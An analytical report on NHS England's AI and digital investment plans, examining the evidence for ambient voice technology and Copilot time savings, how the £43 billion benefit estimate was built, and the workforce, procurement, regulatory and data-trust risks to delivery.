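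Checking a draft reduces the time saved, and an error that nobody catches can harm a patient. In interviews for GOSH DRIVE, clinicians said that invented content, or "hallucinations", was rare but remained a worry. Examples included made-up diagnoses, and symptoms or treatments attributed to the wrong person. One clinician feared that the tool could record something a patient had said as a clinician's recommendation.

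Clinicians complained more often about missing detail. Ambient voice technology was poor at recording negatives, such as the absence of weight loss, which doctors note to show that they have considered a serious illness. It also shortened long accounts too much. A clinician whose patients described traumatic experiences said the tool "would summarise it in two sentences", when the record needed the patient's own words. But it sometimes recorded details about medicines that the clinician had forgotten.

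Accuracy was worse for patients who spoke English as a second language, used slang or talked in fragments. One clinician called the transcript "terrible" for a family in which both parents had learning difficulties. Some clinicians got round the problem by summarising aloud what the patient had said. If other products have the same weakness, patients who find it hardest to explain themselves will get the least reliable notes, and their doctors will save the least time.

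The largest NHS study of ambient voice technology (AVT) does not show how often AVT notes were wrong, or whether they were worse than notes doctors type themselves. At the previous stage of the project, the team scored notes and letters for quality and found no consistent improvement with AVT. The scorers disagreed so much that the team dropped scoring from the main study. The ambulance service did score its phone assessments, and gave AVT notes 98.5% and other notes 98.2%, practically the same.

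Doctors elsewhere have similar reservations. *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* (2026), a pilot survey, found that most preferred AVT to writing notes themselves, but they trusted its accuracy less than a human note-taker's. Many found it useful for recording the patient's history, but fewer found it useful for the physical examination or the reasoning behind a decision, which doctors often don't say aloud. Noise in the department was another problem.

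According to Peek and colleagues, NHS England warned in June 2025 that many AVT products then in use did not meet its standards, and told organisations to pause work with non-compliant suppliers. A good result for TORTUS, which had passed the hospital's security and safety checks, cannot be assumed to apply to those products.

### Copilot: self-reported savings

NHS England made a firmer claim about the time Copilot saves in July 2026 than it had in June. In June, it wrote that the assistant "could free up" an average of two days a month. In July, it wrote that the trial had "led to workers cutting" their administrative time by that amount.

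The claimed saving is based on the 43 minutes a day reported in a 2025 trial with 30,000 staff across 90 NHS organisations. Over 21 working days, that comes to 15 hours, or two days of seven and a half hours. NHS England also converts it to five weeks a year, but this assumes staff work 260 days a year and take no leave. If they work 220 days, the saving is about four weeks.

Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) states that the trial's results rest on "self-reported time savings from participants". Self-reports are unreliable because people tend to remember the time Copilot saved them and forget the time they spent correcting its work. NHS England had still not published the method behind the 43-minute figure when it announced the national rollout in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot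 to 505,000 staff*.

Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* summarises Private Eye magazine's coverage of the results of a later freedom of information request. By this second-hand account, the figure came from 86 case studies that participating organisations had put forward, fewer than 0.3% of the staff in the trial. Accenture, a consultancy that also sells Copilot installations, wrote the report. Elsewhere the report gave savings of 33 minutes a day and of four hours a month, which is about 12 minutes a working day.

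NHS England's totals seem to use the lowest of these figures. Digital Health reported that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month, and Potter reported that the estimate of money saved assumed 100,000 users. If the estimate of hours did too, each user would save exactly four hours a month. At 43 minutes a day, 100,000 users would save about 1.5 million hours a month. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that whoever calculated the 400,000 hours did not use the 43-minute figure.

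Other parts of government have tested Copilot. The figures for the tax office (HMRC) and the Government Digital Service in this table also come from Office Watch.

| Trial | Method | Saving per working day |
|---|---|---|
| NHS, headline figure | Staff estimates, reportedly from 86 case studies | 43 minutes |
| NHS, other figures in the same report | Not stated | 33 minutes and about 12 minutes |
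| Government Digital Service, 20,000 civil servants | Staff estimates | 26 minutes |
| HMRC | Randomised groups | About 12 minutes |

The Department for Business and Trade's *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (2025) used diaries, interviews and observation of staff at work. About 72% of the staff who kept diaries were satisfied with Copilot. It saved time on drafting, summarising research, transcribing meetings, searching for information and brainstorming, but saved little on most other tasks. In the NHS, a medical secretary who drafts letters all day could therefore gain far more than a ward clerk who mainly updates a booking system.

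The most believable average saving is about 12 minutes a day, since the only randomised trial in the table supports it. Newer versions of Copilot may save more time than those in the trials. Even 12 minutes could justify the purchase, which The Next Web values at roughly £120 million, or about £240 for each of the 505,000 staff. But 12 minutes is little more than a quarter of the saving NHS England advertised.

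### From minutes saved to patients seen

NHS England's boldest claim is that AVT could make room for more than 9,000 extra A&E consultations a day. Economists modelling this for GOSH assumed that doctors would spend 80% of the 47 minutes saved, or about 37 minutes, seeing more patients. This gives 0.84 of an extra patient a shift, which the July release rounded up to one. Multiplying 0.84 by England's 11,055 full-time-equivalent A&E doctors gives 9,259.

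That last step holds only if every doctor works a shift every day of the year. The model's annual totals are based on 220 shifts a year, which gives a daily average of about 5,600. The average would be lower still if doctors saved less time or reused less of it.

| Assumptions | Extra A&E patients a day |
|---|---|
| As published | 9,259 |
| Each doctor works 220 shifts a year | About 5,600 |
| As above, and AVT saves 24 minutes a shift instead of 47 | About 2,900 |
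| As above, and doctors use 20% of the saved time for extra patients instead of 80% | About 700 |

The 24-minute figure comes from the teaching hospital study. The 20% figure is a rough inference from a multi-site study cited in the emergency department review. Clinicians in the multi-site study spent 13.4 fewer minutes on the record system for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and saw 0.49 more patients a week. For a clinician with 40 hours of appointments a week, that is 67 minutes saved and about half an extra visit. If a visit takes 20 to 30 minutes, 15% to 22% of the saved time went to extra patients.

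The last row is probably too pessimistic for A&E, where somebody is nearly always waiting. At St George's, clinicians did see more patients. But a faster department doesn't bring in more sick people, so the benefit would be shorter waits or a need for fewer doctors. Either would follow only if patients had been waiting for doctors, because AVT cannot speed up a scan or free a ward bed.

In outpatient clinics, the obstacle is scheduling. Appointments in the GOSH study were about 1.5 minutes shorter with AVT, so a clinician would have to see 12 patients to free enough time for a thirteenth. That patient gets an appointment only if a manager added it to the schedule weeks earlier. Otherwise, the clinic finishes a quarter of an hour early or the doctor catches up on other work.

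When ambulance crews in the study used AVT, they spent an average of 2.8 minutes less at the scene and on hospital handover combined, but they saw 0.7% fewer patients per shift. Only seven clinicians took part, so the fall means little. Still, a crew's workload depends on when the next call comes, so a few spare minutes between calls don't let it treat another patient.

An earlier NHS programme, "releasing time to care", also promised to save time. Acute wards in England began adopting it in 2008, and 70% did so, but Peek and colleagues point out that nobody robustly evaluated whether it released any time.

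Some clinicians in the GOSH interviews used the time saved to chase emails between patients or go home on time. One who handled calls estimated seeing 30% more patients, partly because the work was less tiring. Another worried that managers would now expect "patient after patient after patient", and said typing up notes had been a way of thinking the case through.

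## How the £41 billion benefit estimate was made and how far it holds

NHS England announced £41 billion of benefits in July 2026 and raised the estimate to £43 billion in August. Most of the estimate appears to be saved staff time, which officials convert into pounds using staff costs. These time savings rarely free money to spend. NHS England has published enough to show how it made the estimate, but not enough for anyone outside government to check the total.

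### From £36.8 billion to £43 billion

The estimate has grown each time it has appeared. Digital Health News's report on the leaked plan of March 2026 included two figures for the ten-year benefit, £36.8 billion from Jon Hoeksma of Future Health Intelligence and £36.6 billion from its own account of the plan. The difference may be just a slip. In July, NHS England promised £41 billion "over the next decade", and on 18 August it put the total at £43 billion by March 2036.

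NHS England gave no specific reason for the August increase and never published a breakdown of the £41 billion, so outsiders cannot tell which programme's benefits grew. Part of the earlier rise may come from a wider definition, since officials described the March figure as a productivity benefit, while the later figures are "total benefits" that include better health and lower carbon emissions. The August list also includes the Federated Data Platform, which was not one of the seven programmes in the leaked plan and adds about £0.8 billion.

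The leaked plan is still the only source for when the benefits are due. Officials expected £8.2 billion in the first four years, an average of about £2 billion a year, and the remaining 78% or so in the last six, an average of about £4.8 billion a year. Most of the promised benefit would therefore arrive after the £10 billion runs out in March 2029, and a shortfall might not be obvious until well into the 2030s.

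### What each programme contributes

NHS England built the August total from 261 separate benefits. Assessors chose a confidence percentage for each one and multiplied its value by that percentage, so a benefit worth £100 million at 30% confidence counts as £30 million. The last column of this table is calculated by dividing each programme's published benefit by the highest confidence percentage in its published range, which gives the smallest value the assessors could have started with.

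| Programme | Benefit | Share of total | Number of benefits | Confidence | Minimum before reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing services | £15.9bn | 37% | 71 | 20% to 95% | £16.7bn |
| Frontline Productivity | £15.3bn | 35% | 36 | 2% to 30% | £51.0bn |
| Transforming and Connecting Care | £5.7bn | 13% | 49 | 5% to 70% | £8.1bn |
| Core Infrastructure (approval pending) | £4.8bn | 11% | 19 | 30% to 90% | £5.3bn |
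| Federated Data Platform | £782m | 2% | 43 | 20% to 70% | £1.1bn |
| Establishing Operational Excellence | £739m | 2% | 38 | 10% to 90% | £0.8bn |
| Cyber Improvement | £135m | 0.3% | 5 | 60% | £0.2bn |
| **Total** | **£43.4bn** | | **261** | | **£83bn** |

The assessors therefore removed at least 48% of the original value, and probably much more, since most benefits can't have been at the top of their range. The cuts were deepest in Frontline Productivity, which pays for AVT.

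The NHS in England employs about 1.5 million people. If an hour of their time costs £40 on average, and nearly all of the Frontline Productivity benefit is staff time, £15.3 billion is equivalent to saving each employee about nine minutes per working day over ten years. Before the confidence reduction, the saving would have been at least 29 minutes a day for every employee, including porters and cleaners. An average of nine minutes is ambitious, but it is possible if doctors and nurses save much more than that.

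Patient-facing services and Frontline Productivity together provide 72% of the benefit, but this is not AI's share because both lines also pay for a lot of ordinary technology. The Frontline Productivity benefits include less time wasted on slow connections, searching for patient information and giving out medicines. The patient-facing benefits include fewer missed appointments and the move of contraception consultations from GPs to pharmacies. NHS England gives no separate figure for AVT or the AI triage tool, and does not mention AI in any of its examples under access and triage.

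The seven programmes are also measured in slightly different ways, and the estimates for two of them are cautious. The Federated Data Platform figure covers five years rather than ten and leaves out benefits from before the Spending Review. The cyber figure excludes about £1.2 billion of reduced risk, which NHS England doesn't class as a benefit.

### How saved hours become pounds

NHS England follows the Green Book, the Treasury's rules for estimating the costs and benefits of public spending. It values staff time by multiplying the hours saved by the hourly cost of the staff. It values a shorter hospital stay at the number of bed days released times the cost of a bed day, and avoiding a missed appointment at what the missed appointment would have cost. NHS England then applies the confidence percentage, spreads the benefit over the years in which it expects the benefit to build up, and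 discounts it, giving less weight to benefits that arrive later.

Suppose a trust gives ambient voice technology to 500 clinicians. Each saves 12 minutes a shift, works 220 shifts a year and costs £50 an hour. The assessors choose 30% confidence. They expect a quarter of the benefit in the first year, half in the second and all of it from the third. These figures are invented. The example also uses a real discount rate of 3.5% a year, which was the Treasury's standard rate when NHS England published the estimate.

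| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 500 clinicians × 0.2 hours × 220 shifts | 22,000 hours a year |
| Money value | 22,000 × £50 | £1.1m a year |
| Confidence | £1.1m × 30% | £330,000 a year |
| Phasing | £82,500, then £165,000, then eight years at £330,000 | £2.89m over ten years |
| Discounting | Each year's benefit × that year's discount factor | £2.35m |

Without the last three steps, the trust would have claimed £11 million. Discounting reduced the phased total by only 19%, while the confidence percentage removed 70% of the annual value. The benefit is also proportional to the minutes saved, so it halves if clinicians save six minutes instead of 12. The pilots produced very different savings, so the choice of pilot can affect the result more than any later adjustment by the economists.

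NHS England has not published inputs like these for AVT, but DHSC has done so for the Single Patient Record. *Estimated impact of the introduction of the single patient record* (DHSC, 2026) estimates that the record would save doctors 500,000 hours a year. DHSC started with 150,000 doctors working 2,080 hours a year each, 16% of it on administration, and assumed that the record would cut that administration by 5%. It halved the result for confidence, then halved it again to allow for other programmes contributing to the same saving. A final 20% reduction for variation between places gave 499,200 hours.

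The calculation is simple but has three weaknesses. The 2,080 hours are based on doctors working 52 weeks a year, with no holiday. The 16% comes from a study of doctors in the United States. DHSC gives no source for the 5%, on which the whole estimate depends. The department does call the figures "illustrative estimates, not based on detailed analysis" and plans to update them.

These published estimates also account for very little of the £5.7 billion for Transforming and Connecting Care, which includes the patient record. Besides the hours, DHSC expected £20 million of annual savings, 6,000 fewer hospital admissions and 20,000 fewer A&E visits a year once the record is fully working in 2031. Even at generous values of £100 for an hour, £5,000 for an admission and £500 for an A&E visit, the whole package is worth about £110 million a year. Over ten full years that comes to £1.1 billion,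 less than a fifth of the £5.7 billion. The rest must come from things DHSC did not model in June, such as the planned national genomic record, or from assuming much larger benefits from the patient record.

### Discounting and inflation

NHS England wrongly described discounting as a way "to remove the effects of inflation and the devaluing of money". HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* tells officials to remove general inflation from their figures and also to discount them. The Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) states that discounting "is distinct from adjusting for inflation" and applies only to values already adjusted for inflation.

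The 3.5% rate excludes inflation and has three parts. Half a percentage point reflects society's preference for having things sooner, and one point reflects the risk of a catastrophe that upsets all plans. The other two points reflect the expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The rate for effects on health and life is lower, at 1.5%, because an extra year of life is worth no less to a richer person.

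The mistake may be only in the wording. NHS England says it produced the figures in line with the Green Book, and economists who write business cases know the difference. But if analysts applied only the 3.5% rate to benefits that already included future price rises, they would have overstated the total. With inflation of 2% a year and benefits that build up as in the leaked plan, the correct figure would be about £38 billion instead of £43 billion. If they added inflation to the discount rate but applied it to benefits that excluded price rises, they would have understated the total. Finding out whether they made either error would require seeing the models.

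The Treasury has since cut the standard rate to 3%. It announced the cut on 4 September 2026 (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026), and John Healey confirmed it in the October Budget (University of York, 2026). The cut followed an independent review by two economists, Freeman and Groom, whom James Murray had appointed in December 2025, when he was a Treasury minister. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) concluded that the Treasury's assumption of 2% annual growth in consumption per person was out of date and recommended assuming 1.5%.

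A lower discount rate gives later benefits more weight. With the timing in the leaked plan, the new rate would add about £1.4 billion to the £43 billion. If NHS England's next update is around £45 billion, most of the increase could come from the new rate rather than from additional time savings.

### Staff time is not cash

A cash-releasing benefit reduces costs or raises income, so the NHS has money to spend on something else. For example, a trust can stop paying for its own security system when a national one replaces it. A non-cash-releasing benefit has a money value but leaves the budget unchanged, as when a nurse saves ten minutes a day but still gets the same salary.

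NHS England currently treats all of Frontline Productivity's productivity savings as non-cash-releasing. Frontline Productivity's cash savings come mainly from cloud computing and from systems that track medicines from prescription to patient. For the programme as a whole, NHS England doesn't say how much of the £43 billion is cash and how much is time. Most of its examples for patient-facing services are also time savings, so the cash share is probably small.

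The formula values every saved hour at its full staff cost, whether a doctor spends it on another patient, on emails or on getting home on time. Saved time can be worth as much as cash if the NHS uses it well, for example by seeing more patients with the same staff, as the government wants. The confidence percentages may partly allow for differences in how staff use the time, although NHS England doesn't say so.

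Time savings become cash only if a trust employs fewer people or buys fewer agency shifts. A saved hour can either go to treating more patients, which shortens waits, or reduce staffing costs, so ministers can't promise both from the same hour. Trusts also have to pay for AVT licences every year, and a non-cash benefit doesn't provide the money, however large it is.

NHS England's finance team warned in its February 2026 productivity plan that NHS technology had too often created duplicate processes and increased administration, according to Digital Health News' *NHS productivity data to track trusts’ digital and tech adoption* (2026). The team wrote that technology raises productivity only if clinical practice changes with it. NHS England also says that organisations see more limited benefits if they neglect staff skills and the redesign of work.

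### Where the evidence is stronger and weaker

NHS England accepts that it has less confidence in "more innovative services, such as Ambient Voice Technology or AI-enabled triage", because the evidence for them is weaker. These tools led the July announcement but are among the least certain parts of the estimate that accompanied it. The confidence range of 2% to 30% for Frontline Productivity fits NHS England's view much better than the leaked plan's claim that the case for ambient voice technology is proven.

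Some of the less glamorous technology has a better record. The productivity plan reported that Wayfinder, which lets patients book and manage hospital appointments, had significantly exceeded its benefits target for the year and greatly reduced missed appointments. It also cited "good and growing evidence" that trusts connected to all the App's core services see a 2.5% to 3% improvement in their waiting lists. Well-run trusts may connect sooner, so the App may not have caused all of that improvement. Still, these results help to explain why confidence in some patient-facing benefits is as high as 95%. The benefits also depend on patients using the App, and Tim Horton of the Health Foundation told Pulse (2026) that the NHS must monitor how many take up its new tools.

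The Federated Data Platform is the best documented of the seven programmes because NHS England has published both its benefits and its methods in detail. However, Digital Health News noted a Financial Times analysis suggesting that a small number of hospitals accounted for much of the reduction in waiting lists attributed to the platform. The platform makes up less than 2% of the £43 billion, and no comparable publication exists for the two largest lines.

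Double counting is another risk with 261 benefits. NHS England lists fewer unnecessary referrals as a benefit of specialist advice to GPs, and fewer avoidable referrals as a separate benefit of better referral data, so the same prevented referral could be counted under both. DHSC's method for the Single Patient Record includes reductions for such overlaps. NHS England may have made similar reductions, but it mentions only adjustments for optimism and confidence.

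At least one item may not benefit society. NHS England expects to remove people who are wrongly on GP lists, which would reduce payments to practices because they are paid for each registered patient. The NHS budget would gain what the practices lose. The Green Book tells officials to count costs and benefits for UK society as a whole, so the gain and the loss cancel out. The item is one of 71 on the patient-facing line, so its effect on the total is probably small.

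The table below tests the August total against some of these doubts. Each row changes one thing.

| Change | Effect | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure does not get final approval | −£4.8bn | £38.6bn |
| Frontline Productivity delivers half of its estimate | −£7.7bn | £35.7bn |
| Analysts left 2% annual inflation in the figures | −£5.1bn | £38.3bn |
| Officials use the new 3% discount rate | +£1.4bn | £44.7bn |

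The first three changes together would leave about £27 billion. None of them is a forecast. The NHS could also beat the estimate, because a benefit counted at 10% of its value could turn out to be worth much more than the amount counted.

### Why £41 billion divided by £10 billion is not a return

Dividing the July release's £41 billion of benefits by its £10 billion of spending doesn't give a valid return of about £4 per pound, because the spending covers three years and the benefits cover ten. The tools will go on costing money throughout that decade. If AVT licences cost £200 million a year, as in the first year of the leaked plan, they would add £1.4 billion between April 2029 and March 2036. The £10 billion also excludes trusts' own contributions and the cost of staff time spent on training.

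The £41 billion and the £10 billion also cover different things. The £41 billion counts only benefits from the national technology portfolio, which receives part of the £10 billion, and NHS England expects further benefits from the other investments. The £10 billion probably includes the cost of keeping existing systems running. The budget is in cash terms, while the benefits are discounted. Correcting some of these mismatches would raise the ratio of benefits to spending and correcting others would lower it, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

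A benefit-cost ratio divides a project's discounted benefits by its discounted costs over its whole life. Under the Green Book, officials also compare the project with what would happen without it, and work out how far a key assumption could change before the project stopped being worthwhile. For AVT, that would mean working out how many minutes a clinician must save to justify the cost of the licence. NHS England has published neither the ratios nor these break-even points.

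### NHS England's defence

NHS England's main reply to doubts about the estimate is that it applied "significant adjustments throughout the portfolio" for uncertainty and used the most prudent calculations. The size of the reductions supports this, but they may not be accurate. NHS England notes that adjustments should ideally come from an organisation's own evidence, whereas it relied on experienced assessors and workshops. Their judgement matters most where confidence is low. Lowering confidence in a benefit from 30% to 25% cuts its value by a sixth, while lowering it from 95% to 90% cuts it by about a twentieth.

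It also argues that the Green Book suits digital projects poorly. It cites the *Performance review of digital spend*, a 2025 review by the Treasury and the government's technology department, which found that the methods require unrealistic certainty about plans and benefits at the start. Software teams often work in short stages and change course as they learn, so they can't know in advance what they will build in year six. In the review, officials also promised guidance on applying the Green Book correctly to digital business cases. The government's *Digital and Data Benefits Framework 2026* now gives departments evidence and methods for valuing the benefits of digital projects, with a worked example of how to adjust for optimism.

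This is a fair criticism of the Green Book, but it also weakens the case for announcing a single figure of £41 billion. If nobody can be certain what the projects will produce over ten years, it would be more honest to give a range. The Green Book requires officials to explain clearly where the uncertainty comes from. NHS England did that in August, six weeks after the figure was announced, but still gave no upper and lower estimate for the total.

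The August breakdown partly answers Heneghan and Jefferson's complaint that there was no public modelling behind the £41 billion. The categories, formulas and confidence ranges are now public, but the number of hours, the cost per hour and the assumed number of users for each tool are not. NHS England says every investment has a full business case, although it describes the one for Core Infrastructure as interim, and it has not published the cases in full.

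Publishing more would have a precedent. Since 2017, departments have committed to giving Parliament a summary when the senior official responsible for the money has assessed one of the largest government projects. The UK government's *Frontline Digitisation Programme* (2026) is such a summary for the predecessor of Frontline Productivity. Pye reported that Healey announced a review of NHS productivity and AI in October. That review could also test the estimate if the reviewers get access to the business cases. The most useful numbers to publish would be how many minutes NHS England assumes AVT saves and what share of them it expects to be used for care.

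## Whether the NHS can deliver the programme and keep its funding

The biggest threat to the programme is a shortage of people to install the technology and help staff use it. NHS England is losing about a quarter of its workforce during the programme's first year. The funding looks safer for now. The government has not announced a cut to the £10 billion, but in October 2026 it took £1 billion from the health department's capital budget without saying publicly whether any of that would come from technology.

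### Digital staff and the merger

Officials wrote in the leaked plan of March 2026 that staffing "at both local and national levels" risked a digital vacancy rate of about 35%, Digital Health News reported. Jon Hoeksma of Future Health Intelligence spoke as if up to 35% of roles were already unfilled. A month later, the University of York's *NHS digital revolution a motor car without an engine* (2026) gave a vacancy rate of only 10% for technical digital roles, based on statistics from November 2025.

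Both figures could be right. The 10% covers technical posts before most of the redundancies, while the 35% is a warning about digital posts in general. Vacancy rates can also mislead, because a trust that abolishes an empty post lowers its rate without hiring anyone.

NHS England told integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services, to cut their running costs by up to half, and told trusts to reverse half of the growth in their corporate costs. Digital staff could reduce bureaucracy, but they often count as corporate overheads, so cuts aimed at bureaucracy fall on them. One chief information officer told the York researchers that he had to "serve more coffees and use less milk". In November 2026 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, said the redundancies at care boards must not undermine local services, according to Healthcare Today's *Experienced and skilled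 staff must be protected amid Integrated Care Board cuts* (2026).

The merger of NHS England into DHSC adds to the job losses. Dunton (2026) reported in *DHSC details timeline for completion of NHS England 'merger'* that the enlarged department should start work in April 2027. NHS England, DHSC and the care boards are due to cut 18,000 roles between them by March 2028. The government expects the redundancies to cost £1 billion to £1.3 billion and to save £1 billion a year by the end of this parliament.

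By June 2026, NHS England had approved more than 3,700 voluntary redundancies and over 700 people had left, according to Ansari's *Board Committee updates* (June 2026). The rest were due to leave by March 2027.

NHS England's own board members were worried about whether the NHS could deliver the programme. *Board Committee updates* (Bailie, 2026) reports that its technology committee called the redundancy scheme a "material and currently unmitigated risk" because it was drawing scarce specialists away from cyber security. Managers had proposed speeding up some programmes, but nobody had yet assessed whether the NHS could deliver them. The committee also noted that the benefits of the Single Patient Record were due in 2030, later than public statements implied. It did think the teams were making "genuine progress".

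The official response has been fairly general. NHS England (2026) recorded in its March board minutes that it was reviewing resources and priorities. Ansari's *Board Committee updates* (March 2026) reports that the directorate's leaders were keeping the effect on digital work under "close review". Wes Streeting, then Health Secretary, had told MPs that digital skills were something "we absolutely don't want to lose", according to Digital Health News' *Abolishing NHSE diverts attention from local staffing shortages*.

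There has been more progress on leadership. In March, the technology committee complained that no permanent executives were in charge. By July, Rob Thompson was leading technology for both DHSC and NHS England, and NHS England had appointed a chief technology officer, as Potter (2026) reported in *Kevin Humphries*.

NHS England also plans to buy in some of the skills it lacks. It has acknowledged that it cannot meet key digital requirements of the 10 Year Health Plan in-house, according to HSJ's *NHSE seeks external digital support as job cuts continue*. It asked companies about supplying up to 68 full-time-equivalent staff for work such as clinical safety and medical device regulation.

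In *Outsourcing won't fix the NHS digital workforce gap*, Lee Rickles, chief information officer at a trust in Humberside, argued that NHS England should move its own experts into the 68 roles before it loses them to companies that will sell their skills back "at a higher price". The 68 roles are few compared with 3,700 redundancies, but they are for the kinds of specialist who check whether software such as the AI triage tool is safe. Contractors may fill the gap quickly, but they take much of what they learn with them when they leave.

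The merger still needs Parliament's approval. In September 2026, the Institute for Government's *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* (2026) raised the possibility that the new ministers would change course, but DHSC's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026) still listed abolition as an aim on 12 November. In late October, the Health Foundation published its *Briefing* (2026) for the Bill's committee stage in the House of Lords. The Bill also includes the Single Patient Record, so a dispute over NHS England could delay the record too.

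### Why note-taking tools need a working record system

Thompson told Digital Health News that "what doesn't work is AVT that isn't integrated with the EPR". The problem arises after the software has drafted the note.

With an integrated tool, a doctor opens the patient's record and starts recording, and the draft note appears in the same record for the doctor to correct and approve. With a standalone tool, the doctor may have to find the patient again in a second program, then copy the text across. This takes time and makes it easier to put a note in the wrong patient's record. If the note arrives as one block of text, somebody may also have to enter a new allergy separately before the EPR can warn the next doctor about it.

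Even small delays matter because AVT saves little time per appointment. Clinic appointments in the Great Ormond Street study were about 1.5 minutes shorter with AVT. If copying a note takes one minute, two-thirds of that saving disappears.

The preference for integration could also help the companies that sell EPRs. According to Clover, at least one large EPR supplier asked NHS managers not to buy AVT because the supplier would eventually offer its own. A trust that waits might avoid a second contract, but its clinicians keep typing notes until then and the EPR supplier faces less competition. Thompson said NHS England was not prescribing which company should provide the technology.

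North West Anglia, the trust that runs Peterborough's hospital, faces an awkward choice. It can buy a standalone tool now and probably pay to connect it later, or its clinicians can wait for a new EPR. In July 2026, six days before he left office, James Murray promised to replace the trust's EPR and its supporting infrastructure, but he gave no completion date. He also offered help with costs and said the government would pair the trust with NHS organisations that had solved similar problems, according to Westminster Brief.

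Other trusts also started with limited digital systems. In March 2025, 19 trusts had no EPR, although all were buying or installing one, according to HTN's *NHS England board discuss EPR coverage, digital maturity* (2025). NHS England expected 96% of trusts to have an EPR by March 2026, but only 70% were on track to meet its basic standard of digital maturity.

An EPR does not guarantee that staff can find what they need. Katie Lam, an MP who spent a day with a palliative care team in Ashford, told the Commons that staff lost "a huge amount of time" clicking through old systems full of PDFs. A note-taking tool would not fix that, because the delay is in finding information rather than writing it down.

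### Paying for change and for community services

Officials planned to spend half of the programme's investment on changing how services work rather than on buying technology. That half would pay for costs such as training, project staff and redesigned clinics.

Health Innovation Network's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2026) draws on a discussion between trusts, suppliers and NHS England. Participants concluded that the benefit of ambient voice technology (AVT) depends on clinical leadership, training, note templates that suit real work, and bottlenecks elsewhere. The network recommends that services decide how they want to use the saved time before they start.

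Elizabeth O'Mahony, NHS England's chief financial officer, said in her February 2026 productivity plan that trusts must sometimes remove old systems as well as install new ones, or they pay for both. Digital Health News reported that she suggested the NHS could enforce the use of proven technology through the prices it pays for care.

Change needs people to manage it, and the NHS is losing many of those who know how. A trust can order 1,000 licences in an afternoon but may need months to rewrite templates and train 1,000 clinicians. Managers under pressure to spend a budget by March may therefore find it easier to buy licences.

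The plan to put half of Frontline Productivity's £2.5 billion into community services faces a similar problem. That share is £1.25 billion, or about £310 million a year over four years, but the first central money for AVT is for A&E and outpatient departments. If community services received nothing in the first year, they would need about £420 million in each of the other three.

Community services may not be ready to spend the funding. In March 2026, Bailie reported that detailed work on the requirements for "neighbourhood technology" had not begun because there was no clear vision to base it on. Neighbourhood teams bring together staff who care for patients close to home, so their needs overlap heavily with those of community services.

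One official answer is to buy systems centrally. The government's 10 Year Health Plan promised a national platform that any NHS provider could use to monitor patients at home. Clover saw this as a solution to the weakening of the care boards, which might otherwise have bought such systems.

To support ambient voice technology, NHS England has set up a centre of excellence and offers trusts money and practical help through Frontline Productivity. All 15 of England's health innovation networks, regional bodies that help the NHS adopt new technology, are also running a support scheme. *New programme to support meaningful adoption of ambient voice technology* (Jary, 2026) says the scheme should give the NHS a clearer understanding of the technology's value by 2028. The NHS will have spent much of the £10 billion by then.

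### Buying ambient voice technology

The government's 10 Year Health Plan described the problem with AVT as "not one of adoption but of scale" and promised to speed up its use. Clover thought adoption was a problem too, citing NHS England's June 2025 warning about products that did not meet its standards. Suppliers were competing hard for a market the NHS valued at £400 million. Salespeople frequently approached trusts, and investors were pressing some AI companies for returns.

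A purchasing framework for AVT already existed when NHS England sent the warning, so a framework alone does not keep unsuitable products out. The government then promised a new national framework for 2026 to 2027. It is unclear whether that framework has opened, but by December 2026 a national registry listed around 30 AVT suppliers. The registry narrows the choice, though a trust must still work out which product suits its clinics and connects to its EPR.

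In the Midlands, by contrast, NHS England's regional team chose Heidi Health as its sole supplier in July 2026, as Robinson (2026) reported in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*. The deal gives 1,239 GP practices and 15 hospital and community trusts a single way to buy the tool. Together they have more than 70,000 clinicians, which is the number who could get the tool rather than the number using it.

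Ravinder Sahota, who leads technology at two of the region's hospital groups, said the team had prepared the safety case and business case so that other trusts "would not have to start from scratch". This could greatly help smaller trusts while digital staff are scarce. But 15 trusts may depend on one company's prices and on its ability to connect to all their record systems. A weakness in the product, such as poor transcription of some accents, could affect patients across the region.

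Some of the evidence for the deal is also indirect. Robinson linked the decision to results from the Great Ormond Street study, which tested a product from TORTUS, not Heidi. The region did have local results. One rheumatology service cut its backlog of letters from six months to 14 days, though a determined effort to clear old letters could account for some of the improvement.

### The rules for medical AI

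Trusts are buying AI while the government is still changing the rules that govern it in healthcare. A National Commission set up to advise on those rules published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The government replied on 6 October in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). It accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026).

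The MHRA and ministers still have to turn many of these promises into working rules, because accepting a recommendation does not change the law. The health plan had set 2026 as the date for a new framework for medical devices, including AI. Clover thought even that could be a little slow for companies that needed to start earning money.

AVT is the least settled case. The MHRA has treated it as an administrative tool that needs little oversight, but in May 2026 DHSC and NHS England were discussing joint guidance on its use and whether it needs regulation, according to Dash's *Board Committee updates* (2026). The answer may depend on whether the software only writes down a conversation, much as a dictation machine does, or also suggests a diagnosis, which could influence treatment.

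Stricter rules would reassure clinicians, but trusts that have already signed contracts might have to change products and retrain staff if their supplier could not meet the new standard. A trust can reduce that risk by signing a short contract or one that it can end if the rules change.

### Patient trust and the Palantir query

The programme also needs patients to trust the NHS with more of their data. In 2026 the National Data Guardian, an independent official who advises on the use of health information, asked NHS England how Palantir staff had gained access to patient data in the Federated Data Platform. Digital Health News reported that the official had not known about the access.

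The query does not show that anyone at Palantir misused data. Engineers sometimes need access to repair or test a system, so there may have been a proper reason for it. It is more worrying that the country's adviser on patient data did not know about the access. It is unclear how many people had it, what they could see, or how NHS England replied.

NHS England will find this harder to dismiss as more hospitals use the platform. All acute, community and mental health providers must use it by 2028-29, so patients who distrust Palantir could not avoid it by choosing another hospital. Clover noted that earlier government attempts to keep control of health data had failed amid public suspicion, and the Single Patient Record will bring together far more sensitive information. GPs must give permission for their data to enter the record, and they may share their patients' doubts.

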